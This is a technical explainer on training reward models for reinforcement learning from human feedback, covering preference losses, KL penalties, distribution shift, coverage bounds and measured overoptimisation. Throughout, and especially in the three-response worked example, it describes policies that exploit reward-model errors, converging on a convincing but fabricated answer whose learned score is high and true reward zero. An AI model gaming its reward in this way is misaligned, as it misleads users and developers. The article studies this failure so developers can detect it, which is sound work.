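# Which States to Label When Training a Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning

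## What is a reward model trained on, and where is it then used?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number, the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. In a video game, the reward can simply be the score. There is no ready-made score for a good summary or considerate driving, so engineers often train a second program, called a reward model, to produce one. The reward model is a neural network, fitted to human judgements, that predicts how good a situation or an action is. Training a reward model this way and then using it to train the agent is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the main strategy for adjusting large language models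 before release.

People can judge only a tiny part of what an agent might do, so someone has to choose which situations to show them. The choice is hard because the agent changes as it trains and ends up in situations it did not meet at the start.

### States, policies and visits

A state is the situation at a given moment. In driving, for example, it includes where the car is, how fast it is going, and what the other cars are doing. An action is what the agent does next. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is usually a neural network, and it assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots$

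Two policies in the same environment can spend their time in quite different places. The visitation distribution of a policy records how often it reaches each state and takes each action there. For episodes of $T$ steps one can write it as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

that is, the chance of finding the agent in state $s$ taking action $a$, averaged over the episode. A beginner on a racing circuit has a visitation distribution that piles up around the starting line and the first ditch. A good driver's covers the whole lap, mostly at speed. Training changes which states come up, as well as what the agent does in them.

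The same scheme applies to language models if the prompt is treated as the state and the whole response as the action, so that a trajectory has a single step. Users or a dataset supply the prompts, and training changes only the responses. For language models, "labelled states" is shorthand for labelled pairs of a prompt and a response.

### Why have a separate reward model?

Deep reinforcement learning needs far too much experience for people to score everything the agent does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) put the requirement at hundreds or thousands of hours. With a reward model, they needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

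*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives further reasons to separate the reward model, which learns what to achieve, from the policy, which learns how to achieve it. Anyone who understands the learned reward function knows what the agent is optimising for, even if the agent still behaves clumsily. When something goes wrong, engineers can ask whether the reward model misrepresents the user's intentions or the policy is bad at earning a sensible reward. They can also switch to a more capable agent when one becomes available. People have to evaluate only outcomes, because the learning algorithm handles credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to an outcome. These benefits depend on an assumption that Leike and colleagues state explicitly: for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They concede that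 yes-or-no questions are an exception, unless the user also wants an explanation.

Once the reward model is in place, the policy learns from its scores instead of directly from people. This is awkward because the reward model will score any state, including states that no person has ever looked at.

### From comparisons to a score

Christiano and colleagues found that people compare two pieces of behaviour much more consistently than they assign absolute marks, and most later projects also ask for comparisons. The usual way to turn these into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

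$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. Training adjusts the network's estimate $\hat r$ so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

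where $y_w$ is the response the person chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and the average runs over the labelled pairs. The probability distribution from which those pairs came is the labelled distribution. Nothing in the loss refers to responses outside it.

The formula uses only the difference between two responses' scores, so adding the same amount $c(x)$ to the score of every response to a prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged, as Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence*. The zero point is therefore arbitrary and can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of 3 for a summary of one article and 1 for a summary of another does not mean that the first summary is better. The arbitrary zero point does not harm the policy, which only has to choose among responses to the same prompt, but a raw score on its own does not measure how good a response is.

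Comparisons also omit other information. Zhao imagines a rater who compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the more cautious one to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution relative to brevity, or how the same person would rank two longer answers. The network has to infer this from many other comparisons, and it may generalise badly where there were few.

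### The pipeline for a language model

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a project at OpenAI, shows the usual sequence. The researchers wanted a model that summarises Reddit posts, so they took a pretrained language model and trained it further on summaries that the posters had written. The resulting supervised model was their reference policy, the starting policy that the model is kept close to in later training. They then gathered summaries of each post from several sources, including the reference policy, the current policy, various baselines and the posters, and asked paid labellers to pick the better of two. They released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model began as a copy of the supervised model with a new output layer that produces a single number. After training it, they shifted its scores so that the posters' summaries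 averaged 0. In the last stage, the policy wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring summaries more likely.

That last stage does not use the bare score. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The difference in square brackets, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It measures how far the policy has drifted and equals zero when the two are identical. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues used this KL penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its outputs from straying too far from the reward model's training examples.

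How well it does the second job depends on $\beta$. For a fixed reward, the best policy under the penalised objective has a known form, which Zhao derives:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Suppose every response to a prompt scores 0 except one, which scores 2, and the reference policy produces that one once in a million tries. The optimised policy produces it about seven times in a million with $\beta = 1$, but 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. If the score of 2 is an error, the labellers probably had no chance to correct it, because even 100,000 responses sampled from the reference policy would have less than a one in ten chance of including that response. Real training only approximates this optimum, since nobody can enumerate all possible responses, but the example shows how a policy can come to produce mostly responses that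 were almost absent from the labels.

### The pipeline in simulated control

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games, where an episode has many steps. Their labellers compared pairs of one- to two-second clips, and the researchers applied the Bradley-Terry formula to the sum of the predicted rewards over each clip. A constant added to the reward at every step also cancels here when the clips are equally long, so the researchers normalized the predicted rewards to have a mean of zero.

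The control pipeline has no counterpart to the reference policy. The agent starts with random weights, which are not worth staying near, so no penalty ties it to them. The agent acts, people compare its behavior, and the reward model is fitted, all at the same time. On eight robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons, the results were more mixed.

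### A stand-in for human judgement

The robotics tasks and games had a true reward, which the experimenters hid from the agent and used afterwards to check it. Language tasks have no such reward, and paying people to judge every stage of every training run is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, set aside a tenth of these for testing, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, and optimised policies against the smaller models. Because the gold model can score any response automatically, they could track its score throughout as a substitute for the true reward. Researchers use this method to measure overoptimisation, in which the learned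 reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

The gold model is normally much larger than the models trained on its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and the difference in size imitates this limitation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used the same design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where a gold model of 70 billion parameters labelled data for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. In these experiments, "true" means "according to the gold model". If the gold model was itself fitted to human labels, its scores may not match people's judgments on responses very different from the ones it was trained on.

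### Three distributions that come apart

RLHF involves at least three bodies of data. The labelled distribution is the one the labellers' examples came from. The behaviour trajectories are the sequences of states and actions from which the policy learns, whether or not anyone labelled them. The optimised policy's visitation distribution covers the states the policy reaches after training.

In the Atari driving game Enduro, a player normally tries to overtake, but Christiano and colleagues trained an agent to keep level with the traffic. They gave roughly 1,300 comparisons of short clips. The policy learned from 4 million frames of driving, and the reward model supplied the reward on all of them, so the behaviour trajectories were vastly larger than the labelled set. The finished agent stayed almost exactly even with other moving cars for a substantial part of each episode. An untrained agent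 seldom does this because, as the researchers observe, random exploration rarely gets a car past other cars in this game. A labelled set made up only of early clips would therefore have missed most of what the finished agent does. The researchers kept collecting comparisons during training, but at a falling rate, so early driving received more than its share of the labels. The agent also became confused when the game's background changed. Either the policy or the reward model could have been at fault, since both have to cope with scenery that was rare in their training.

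The three can differ more than this. In a car-racing experiment in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the system learned from random driving how the car moves, the labelled trajectories were artificially constructed, and the agent then drove in a new environment with different starting states.

In the standard formalism for language models, the reward model is trained on one distribution and used on another. In Casper and colleagues' outline, the examples to be labelled come from the initial model, while the final objective averages the predicted reward over examples from the new model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, concludes that good prediction on the labelled distribution does not guarantee good behaviour on the distribution that the optimised policy produces.

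### Accuracy on states the agent has never visited

Leike and colleagues described this difficulty in 2018 under the heading "feedback distribution". Machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs that resemble their training data. But the paper argued that a reward model should also be accurate off-policy, meaning on states the agent has never visited, so that its scores encourage the agent to explore good trajectories it has not yet tried and discourage it from exploring harmful ones.

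The second reason matters most for an agent that plans. An agent that learns only by acting receives a state's score when it reaches that state, which is too late if the state is a crash. An agent with a learned model of its environment can use the reward model to score predicted outcomes before it acts. Leike and colleagues note that such an agent could avoid unsafe behaviour that has never occurred, if the reward model scores that behaviour correctly. They also thought unfamiliar inputs were a more severe problem for the reward model than for the policy. Engineers can sometimes repair a policy that fails on such inputs by training it further, but only if the reward model still scores them correctly.

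They wrote that it was "unclear what a principled solution to this problem would be". In the meantime, they suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator, or widening the training distribution until it covers all relevant cases. The second suggestion does not specify which cases are relevant. Casper and colleagues say that the labelled examples should ideally resemble those the system will encounter in deployment, with extra weight on examples that are difficult for the reward model. This advice is sensible but partly circular, because what the deployed policy will produce depends on the reward model, which nobody can train until the examples are labelled.

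*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) treats the shift between the reward model's training data and the policy's outputs as a separate source of error. Labels collected closer to those outputs can reduce this error, but the paper gives no explicit rule for how many to collect.

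## How can a reward model that passes its test still mislead the policy?

Engineers usually test a reward model on comparisons held back from training. These comparisons come from the same distribution as the training comparisons, so the test can be badly misleading, as an example with only three responses shows.

### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: an ordinary answer, a good answer, and a convincing but fabricated answer. Labellers see each in proportion to how often the reference policy produces it.

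| Response | Probability under the reference policy | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fabricated | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

The reward model scores two responses correctly but greatly overrates the third, a fabricated answer. This mistake has little effect on a test over the labelled distribution, where the mean squared error is only 0.001 × 1² = 0.001. If a tester draws pairs of different responses from the reference policy, nearly all the pairs contain the ordinary answer and the good one, and the reward model ranks about 98.9% of pairs correctly. But the policy that maximises the learned reward always gives the fabricated answer. Its true reward is 0, which is 0.7 below the best policy and also below the reference policy's 0.52.

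A second reward model scores the three responses 0.5, 0.4 and 0. It underrates the good answer, so its mean squared error is nine times larger, and it ranks only about 1.1% of the same pairs correctly. The policy that maximises it gives the ordinary answer and earns 0.5. A developer who chose between the two models by their test results would pick the first, whose policy earns nothing. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar two-point example, in which RLHF lowers the true rate of acceptable answers even though the reward looks predictive in training.

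Experiments with real language models show milder versions of this. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy led to different policies. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied judges, language models that read two stories and name the better one. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before answering, and others answered immediately. On a fixed test set, the reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge of 32 billion parameters. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with answer-only judges reached higher ratings from the same gold judge.

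One pair of training runs is especially close to the example. Training raised the test accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained with the improved judge climbed to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. After the same number of steps, a policy trained with the unimproved judge had a rating of 542. The wider comparison between reasoning and answer-only judges is less certain because the researchers trained the two kinds by different methods, their gold judge was an answer-only model that may share the quirks of that kind, and a small follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

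### A bound on the error

How wrong can the learned reward be about a given policy? Tang, Chen and He give an answer in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Let $D$ be the labelled distribution and $D_\pi$ the distribution of prompts and responses that the policy $\pi$ produces. Write $e = \hat r - r^*$ for the reward model's error on a response, $\hat V(\pi)$ for the policy's average learned reward, and $V^*(\pi)$ for its average true reward. Any KL penalty is the same in both and cancels when one subtracts them, so

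$$\hat V(\pi) - V^*(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e].$$

The difficulty is that the average runs over the policy's responses, and the labels come from $D$. The ratio $w = D_\pi / D$, which records how many times more often the policy produces a response than the labelled distribution does, converts one average into the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{D}[w\,e].$$

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then separates the ratio from the error:

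$$\big|\hat V(\pi) - V^*(\pi)\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_D[e^2]} = C(\pi)\sqrt{L}.$$

Here $L$ is the mean squared error on the labelled distribution, and $C(\pi)$ is the coverage coefficient. The chi-square divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is $\chi^2(D_\pi \Vert D) = \mathbb{E}_D[(w-1)^2]$. Since $w$ averages 1 under $D$, this equals $\mathbb{E}_D[w^2] - 1$, and therefore

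$$C(\pi) = \sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \Vert D)}.$$

A policy whose responses still follow the distribution of the labelled data has $C = 1$. The coefficient grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that were rare in that data. In simulated control, the same derivation works with the visitation distribution in place of $D_\pi$, and the values are then per-step averages.

For the policy that always gives the fabricated answer, $w$ is 1,000 on that answer and 0 elsewhere. So $C = \sqrt{0.001 \times 1000^2} \approx 31.6$, the square root of the training error is about 0.0316, and their product is 1. The actual gap between learned and true reward is also 1, so the bound is exact. This is because the policy always gives the only response that the reward model scores incorrectly.

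A policy under a KL penalty approaches this extreme gradually as the penalty weakens. The next table shows this for the example, using the formula for the optimal penalised policy.

| Penalty coefficient $\beta$ | Share of fabricated answers | Learned reward | True reward | $C$ | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.1% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 1.0% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 1.1 | 0.04 |
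| 0.125 | 3.8% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 0.62 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 78% | 0.93 | 0.15 | 24.5 | 0.78 |
| Towards 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 31.6 | 1.00 |

At first the policy mostly moves from ordinary answers to good ones, and the true reward rises a little. The true reward then falls while the learned reward keeps rising, which is a small example of overoptimisation.

If the developer had labelled the three responses equally often, the same reward model would have had a mean squared error of 0.33 and ranked only a third of the pairs correctly. About 444 of every 1,000 pairs would have compared the fabricated answer with another one, up from about 2 when pairs are drawn from the reference policy. The bound for the fabricating policy is still 1, because the reward model has not changed, but the developer can now see the mistake in the test results and train again.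 If the new model's mean squared error were 0.001 on these evenly spread labels, the error in the learned reward would be at most $\sqrt{3} \times 0.0316 \approx 0.055$ for any policy, whereas the same test result on the original labels was compatible with an error of 1.

Equal labelling works because there are only three responses. With a million responses, the worst coefficient would be 1,000, and labellers would spend nearly all their time on responses that no sensible policy would produce.

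### Accuracy on two policies

Developers care less about the gap between learned and true reward than about regret, the true reward lost by ending up with the trained policy $\hat\pi$ instead of some better policy $\pi_b$. Adding and subtracting the learned values splits regret into three terms:

$$V^*(\pi_b) - V^*(\hat\pi) = \big[V^*(\pi_b) - \hat V(\pi_b)\big] + \big[\hat V(\pi_b) - \hat V(\hat\pi)\big] + \big[\hat V(\hat\pi) - V^*(\hat\pi)\big].$$

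The first bracket is how much the reward model underrates the better policy. The middle bracket cannot be positive if training has maximised the learned reward. The last bracket is how much the reward model overrates the policy that training produced. In the example, the brackets are 0, −0.3 and 1, which add up to the loss of 0.7. For the second reward model, which underrated the good answer, they are 0.3, −0.1 and 0, and the loss is 0.2.

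Applying the bound to the outer brackets gives

$$V^*(\pi_b) - V^*(\hat\pi) \le \big[C(\pi_b) + C(\hat\pi)\big]\sqrt{L}.$$

The labels therefore have to cover both the better policy and the one that optimisation produces. Training may never move towards the better policy if the labels miss it, and the scores that led training to the optimised policy stay uncorrected if that policy is unlabelled. The arbitrary zero point of a preference-trained reward model does not affect this calculation, because adding a constant to the score of every response to a prompt raises one outer bracket and lowers the other by the same amount.

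The inequality also suggests an ideal set of labelled responses, half from $\pi_b$ and half from $\hat\pi$. The ratio $w$ could then not exceed 2 for either policy, so neither coefficient could exceed $\sqrt 2$, however many possible responses there were. In the example, the developer would label good and fabricated answers in equal numbers and no ordinary ones. If the mean squared error on these labels were 0.001, the regret would be at most 0.09. But the developer does not have $\pi_b$, since training is meant to find that kind of policy. Labelling responses from $\hat\pi$ also changes the reward model, and optimisation then produces a different policy, to which this guarantee no longer applies.

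### Why optimisation finds the overestimates

Mean squared error is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of the same size, but the two can affect an optimised policy differently. Suppose the rare response had a true reward of 0.5. If the reward model scored it −0.5, the policy would avoid it, choose the good answer and lose nothing. If the reward model scored it 1.5, the policy would choose it every time and lose 0.2 in true reward.

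Selecting the highest-scoring response tends to produce an overestimate even when the scoring errors average zero. If 1,000 equally good responses have scores with independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest-scoring response has an error of about +0.32 on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens the problem to selective inference in statistics, where an analyst uses the same data to choose a result and to judge it.

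Noise of this simple kind cannot explain why the true reward falls, however. If true reward $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal with a mean of 0, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, the true reward rises half as fast as the learned reward, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues made this point and attributed the fall in true reward in their experiments mainly to the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution. In their example, longer answers might always be better among the labelled examples, so the reward model favours length without limit, even though extra length stops helping beyond some point.

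*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that errors independent of true quality do not cause overoptimisation as long as they are light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare enough. The reward models it examined had light-tailed scores, so it attributes the decline that Gao and colleagues saw to errors that depend on quality. Such dependence can exist even when the errors average zero at every level of quality. In one of the paper's examples, only responses of middling quality have any error, so extremely high scores come almost entirely from those responses, and selecting very strongly for high scores does no better than picking at random.

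Unequal spread is enough to make the true reward rise and then fall. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. The policy draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, a method known as best-of-$n$ sampling. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those of wrong answers have a lower mean $\mu_w$ but a larger standard deviation $\sigma_w$. For small $n$ the higher mean wins. For large $n$ the wider spread wins, and the best wrong answer overtakes the best right one at roughly

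$$n^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

A reward model can score good responses higher on average and still give its highest score to a bad one, if its scores for bad responses spread more widely. The highest of n normally distributed scores is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean. By this estimate, if the means differ by 2 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the highest-scoring bad response overtakes the highest-scoring good one at about 3,000 samples of each. If the standard deviations differ by 1, this happens at about 7. One plausible reason for the wider spread is a shortage of labels on unusual bad responses.

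Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty amplifies high scores exponentially. In *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) therefore judge a reward model by the policy it induces instead of by its error on reference data. They analyse a simplified setting where reward depends on a single hidden direction in random data. Lowering the penalty's weight, $\beta$, increases the reward the policy could gain but also magnifies the errors in learning, so only a limited range of $\beta$ satisfies their conditions.

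In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that rewards under the reference policy are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that the learned scores have the same distribution but may rank responses in the wrong order. With $\beta = 0.1$, their formula implies that 63% of the optimised policy's responses come from the highest-scoring tenth of the reference policy's responses, and under 1% from the lower half. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then only 1.3 nats. They find that a reward model that ranks only the top tenth correctly soon brings the policy close to the optimum.

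A developer needs to check the responses with high learned scores, whatever their quality, as well as good responses that the reward model may have underrated. In Zhang and colleagues' setting, getting the top tenth right also means that no bad response has a score in the top tenth. A check confined to truly good responses would miss the fabricated answer in the example, which has the lowest true reward of the three.

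### Too few labels, or a model that cannot fit everywhere

One reason for a wrong score is a shortage of labels. The fabricated answer has a 37% chance of never appearing among 1,000 responses drawn from the reference policy. Among 100,000 it appears about a hundred times, and a reward model that stores a separate score for each response will learn to score it as worthless. More labels from the same distribution fix this kind of error, but labellers have to read about 999 other responses for each useful one.

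More labels may not help if the reward model can't fit all regions at once. Suppose the true reward depends only on length, and is 0 for short answers (length 1), 1 for medium ones (length 2) and 0 for long ones (length 3). Suppose also that the reward model can only be a straight line. If half the labels are on short answers and half on medium ones, the best line fits both exactly and predicts 2 for long answers. If 1% of the labels are on long answers and the rest are split evenly between short and medium ones, the line that minimises squared error still predicts about 1.8 for long answers, even with unlimited labels. If all the labels were on medium and long answers, the line would slope the other way and overrate short ones.

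Statisticians call this covariate shift under misspecification. Covariate shift means that the inputs change in frequency while the right answer for each input stays the same. Misspecification means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the truth. Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the combination in 2000, and Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to reward models. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that fit best on the reference policy's responses, and $\theta^*$ those that fit best on the responses of the current policy $\pi$. By the definition of "best",

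$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi}(\theta^*),$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\pi}$ is the reward model's loss on the current policy's responses. At the start of training the policies coincide, and so do the two sides. Afterwards they generally differ. Unlimited labels from the reference policy lead to $\theta^\circ$, and the policy needs $\theta^*$, so standard RLHF may fail to reach the best policy however much data and training it gets. The argument depends on misspecification. A reward model that could represent human judgement exactly would have a single best answer wherever labels existed, but Ackermann and colleagues think this generally does not happen. Their remedy is to reweight the existing labels.

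The size of the error depends partly on the fitting method. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that ordinary least squares can multiply the misspecification error by the density ratio between the new and old distributions. In the length example, a constant score of 0.5 is within 0.5 of the truth at every length, but least squares fits the line that is wrong by 1.8 on the rare long answers. The paper gives an algorithm that avoids this amplification.

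Which states to label depends on which of the two causes is responsible. If the neglected region only lacks labels, adding some there improves the model in that region and need not harm it elsewhere. If the model is too limited to fit all regions well, shifting labels toward one region reduces errors there but increases them elsewhere. The labels should then cover the states the policy currently visits, and may have to change when the policy does. The other option is to enlarge the reward model.

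### Overoptimisation measured

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to make the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in 2022. They optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against each learned reward model, by best-of-$n$ sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

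$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. The second peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gently, but it cannot hold near $d = 0$, where its slope would be infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

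$\beta$ shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Like early stopping, the KL penalty kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings. In the example, a penalty likewise keeps the policy away from the fabricated answer without correcting that answer's score.

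All this concerned GPT-3-era models and noiseless labels, and as in any such experiment the gold model may not match what people really want.

Later work found the same general shape of overoptimization in methods that have no separate reward model, so removing that model does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, and its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve.

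Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the number of comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues propose one. They treat the true rewards of possible responses as independent normal variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, and derive two upper bounds on the gain from optimisation. First, a policy that has moved $K$ nats from a reference policy that is independent of the rewards can gain at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Second, $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The data contain no information about the others, so choosing one of those is no better than chance, and the gain cannot exceed that of picking the best labelled response. This second bound grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\log M}$. It is the lower of the two beyond about $\log M$ nats, so optimising further cannot raise the maximum gain. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the second bound by only 41%.

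Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on $M$, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 8{,}192$. The predicted form explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward for their smallest reward model. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so the experiment hardly distinguishes the two, but both fit far better than growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root. The theory assumes that pairs are chosen without knowledge of their rewards and that a label on one response carries no information about another. The slow growth therefore describes labels collected under these assumptions, and the researchers leave adaptive collection to future work.

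### When the coefficient is huge or infinite

The coverage coefficient $C$ can be very large even when the KL divergence is modest. If the labels come from the initial policy and no two responses have the same score, best-of-$n$ sampling has $C = n/\sqrt{2n-1}$. Raising $n$ from 1,000 to 60,000 increases the KL divergence only from 5.9 to 10 nats, but it increases $C$ from 22 to 173. For any policy, $C$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so a KL divergence of 20 nats implies a $C$ of at least 22,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound would then be informative only if the mean squared error $L$ were below about two billionths. Developers cannot check that from comparisons anyway, because $L$ is measured against the true reward, and Tang and colleagues note that the true reward cannot be observed from pairwise labels.

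The coefficient is infinite when the policy does something that had zero probability under the labelled distribution, such as driving on a part of the circuit that the labelled clips never reached. The reward model could give any score there and still pass its test perfectly. In theory, this never happens with language models because, as Ackermann and colleagues observe, they give every possible response some positive probability. In practice, many of those probabilities are far too small for the response to appear among the labels.

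The scores may still be right, because the bound describes the worst case, in which the errors fall on exactly the answers the policy chooses. If the example's mean squared error of 0.001 came entirely from overrating the ordinary answer by 0.033, the optimised policy would still choose the good answer and lose nothing. $C$ also ignores generalisation, because it compares only probabilities. A reward model that had learned from other prompts to penalise fabrication might score the fabricated answer correctly even if that answer had never been labelled. Coverage measures based on the model's features try to account for this. When $C$ is very large, the old test result no longer supports the scores the policy receives, and checking them requires other evidence.

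## Why can the policy learn from states that nobody labelled?

A reward model is a function, so it can score states that no labeller saw. The labels only have to determine that function, just as two points determine an entire straight line.

The policy also has to learn where its actions lead, and labels don't contain that information. It learns this from the behaviour trajectories, which record what the agent did in each state and which state followed. These trajectories often take little human effort to collect, because a robot can run overnight unattended and the reward model can add the missing rewards later.

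### Filling in the rewards

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. For a recorded step in which $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The recording supplies $s$, $a$ and $s'$, and the reward model supplies $\hat r$. No term in the formula depends on whether a person has looked at this step.

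Suppose a robot arm has to put a block in a box, and labellers have marked a few camera images as showing the block inside or outside the box. One unlabelled recording shows the arm picking up the block and then dropping it on the table. Another starts with the block already in the gripper and ends with it in the box. The reward model gives the image of the block in the box a high score. This raises the estimated value of holding the block, which in turn raises the value of picking it up. The policy can therefore learn the whole task even though neither recording shows all of it.

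If both recordings ended with the block on the table, more labels would not help, because the data would not show how to get the block into the box. Even with perfect recordings, the reward model would have to guess the score of a filled box, which is the goal, if no labelled image showed one.

### When labels determine the reward elsewhere

How well the labels generalize to unlabelled states depends on the form of the reward function. The easiest case to analyse is a reward that is linear in known features. Each state-action pair has a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of measurable properties, and the reward is $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where $\theta$ is a vector of unknown weights.

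Suppose a linear reward model describes a car by two features, whether it is moving and whether it is in its lane. A labeller gives 0.3 to a car moving outside its lane, (1,0), and 0.5 to a car standing still in its lane, (0,1). The weights must then be 0.3 and 0.5, so a car moving in its lane, (1,1), scores 0.8 even though nobody labelled that state. For a policy that always drives in its lane, the coverage coefficient in the chi-square bound is infinite, yet the score is exactly right if the true reward is linear. If the labels are noisy, with equal numbers of independent labels at (1,0) and (0,1), the standard error at (1,1) is $\sqrt2$ times the error at either labelled state, so matching their precision takes twice as many labels.

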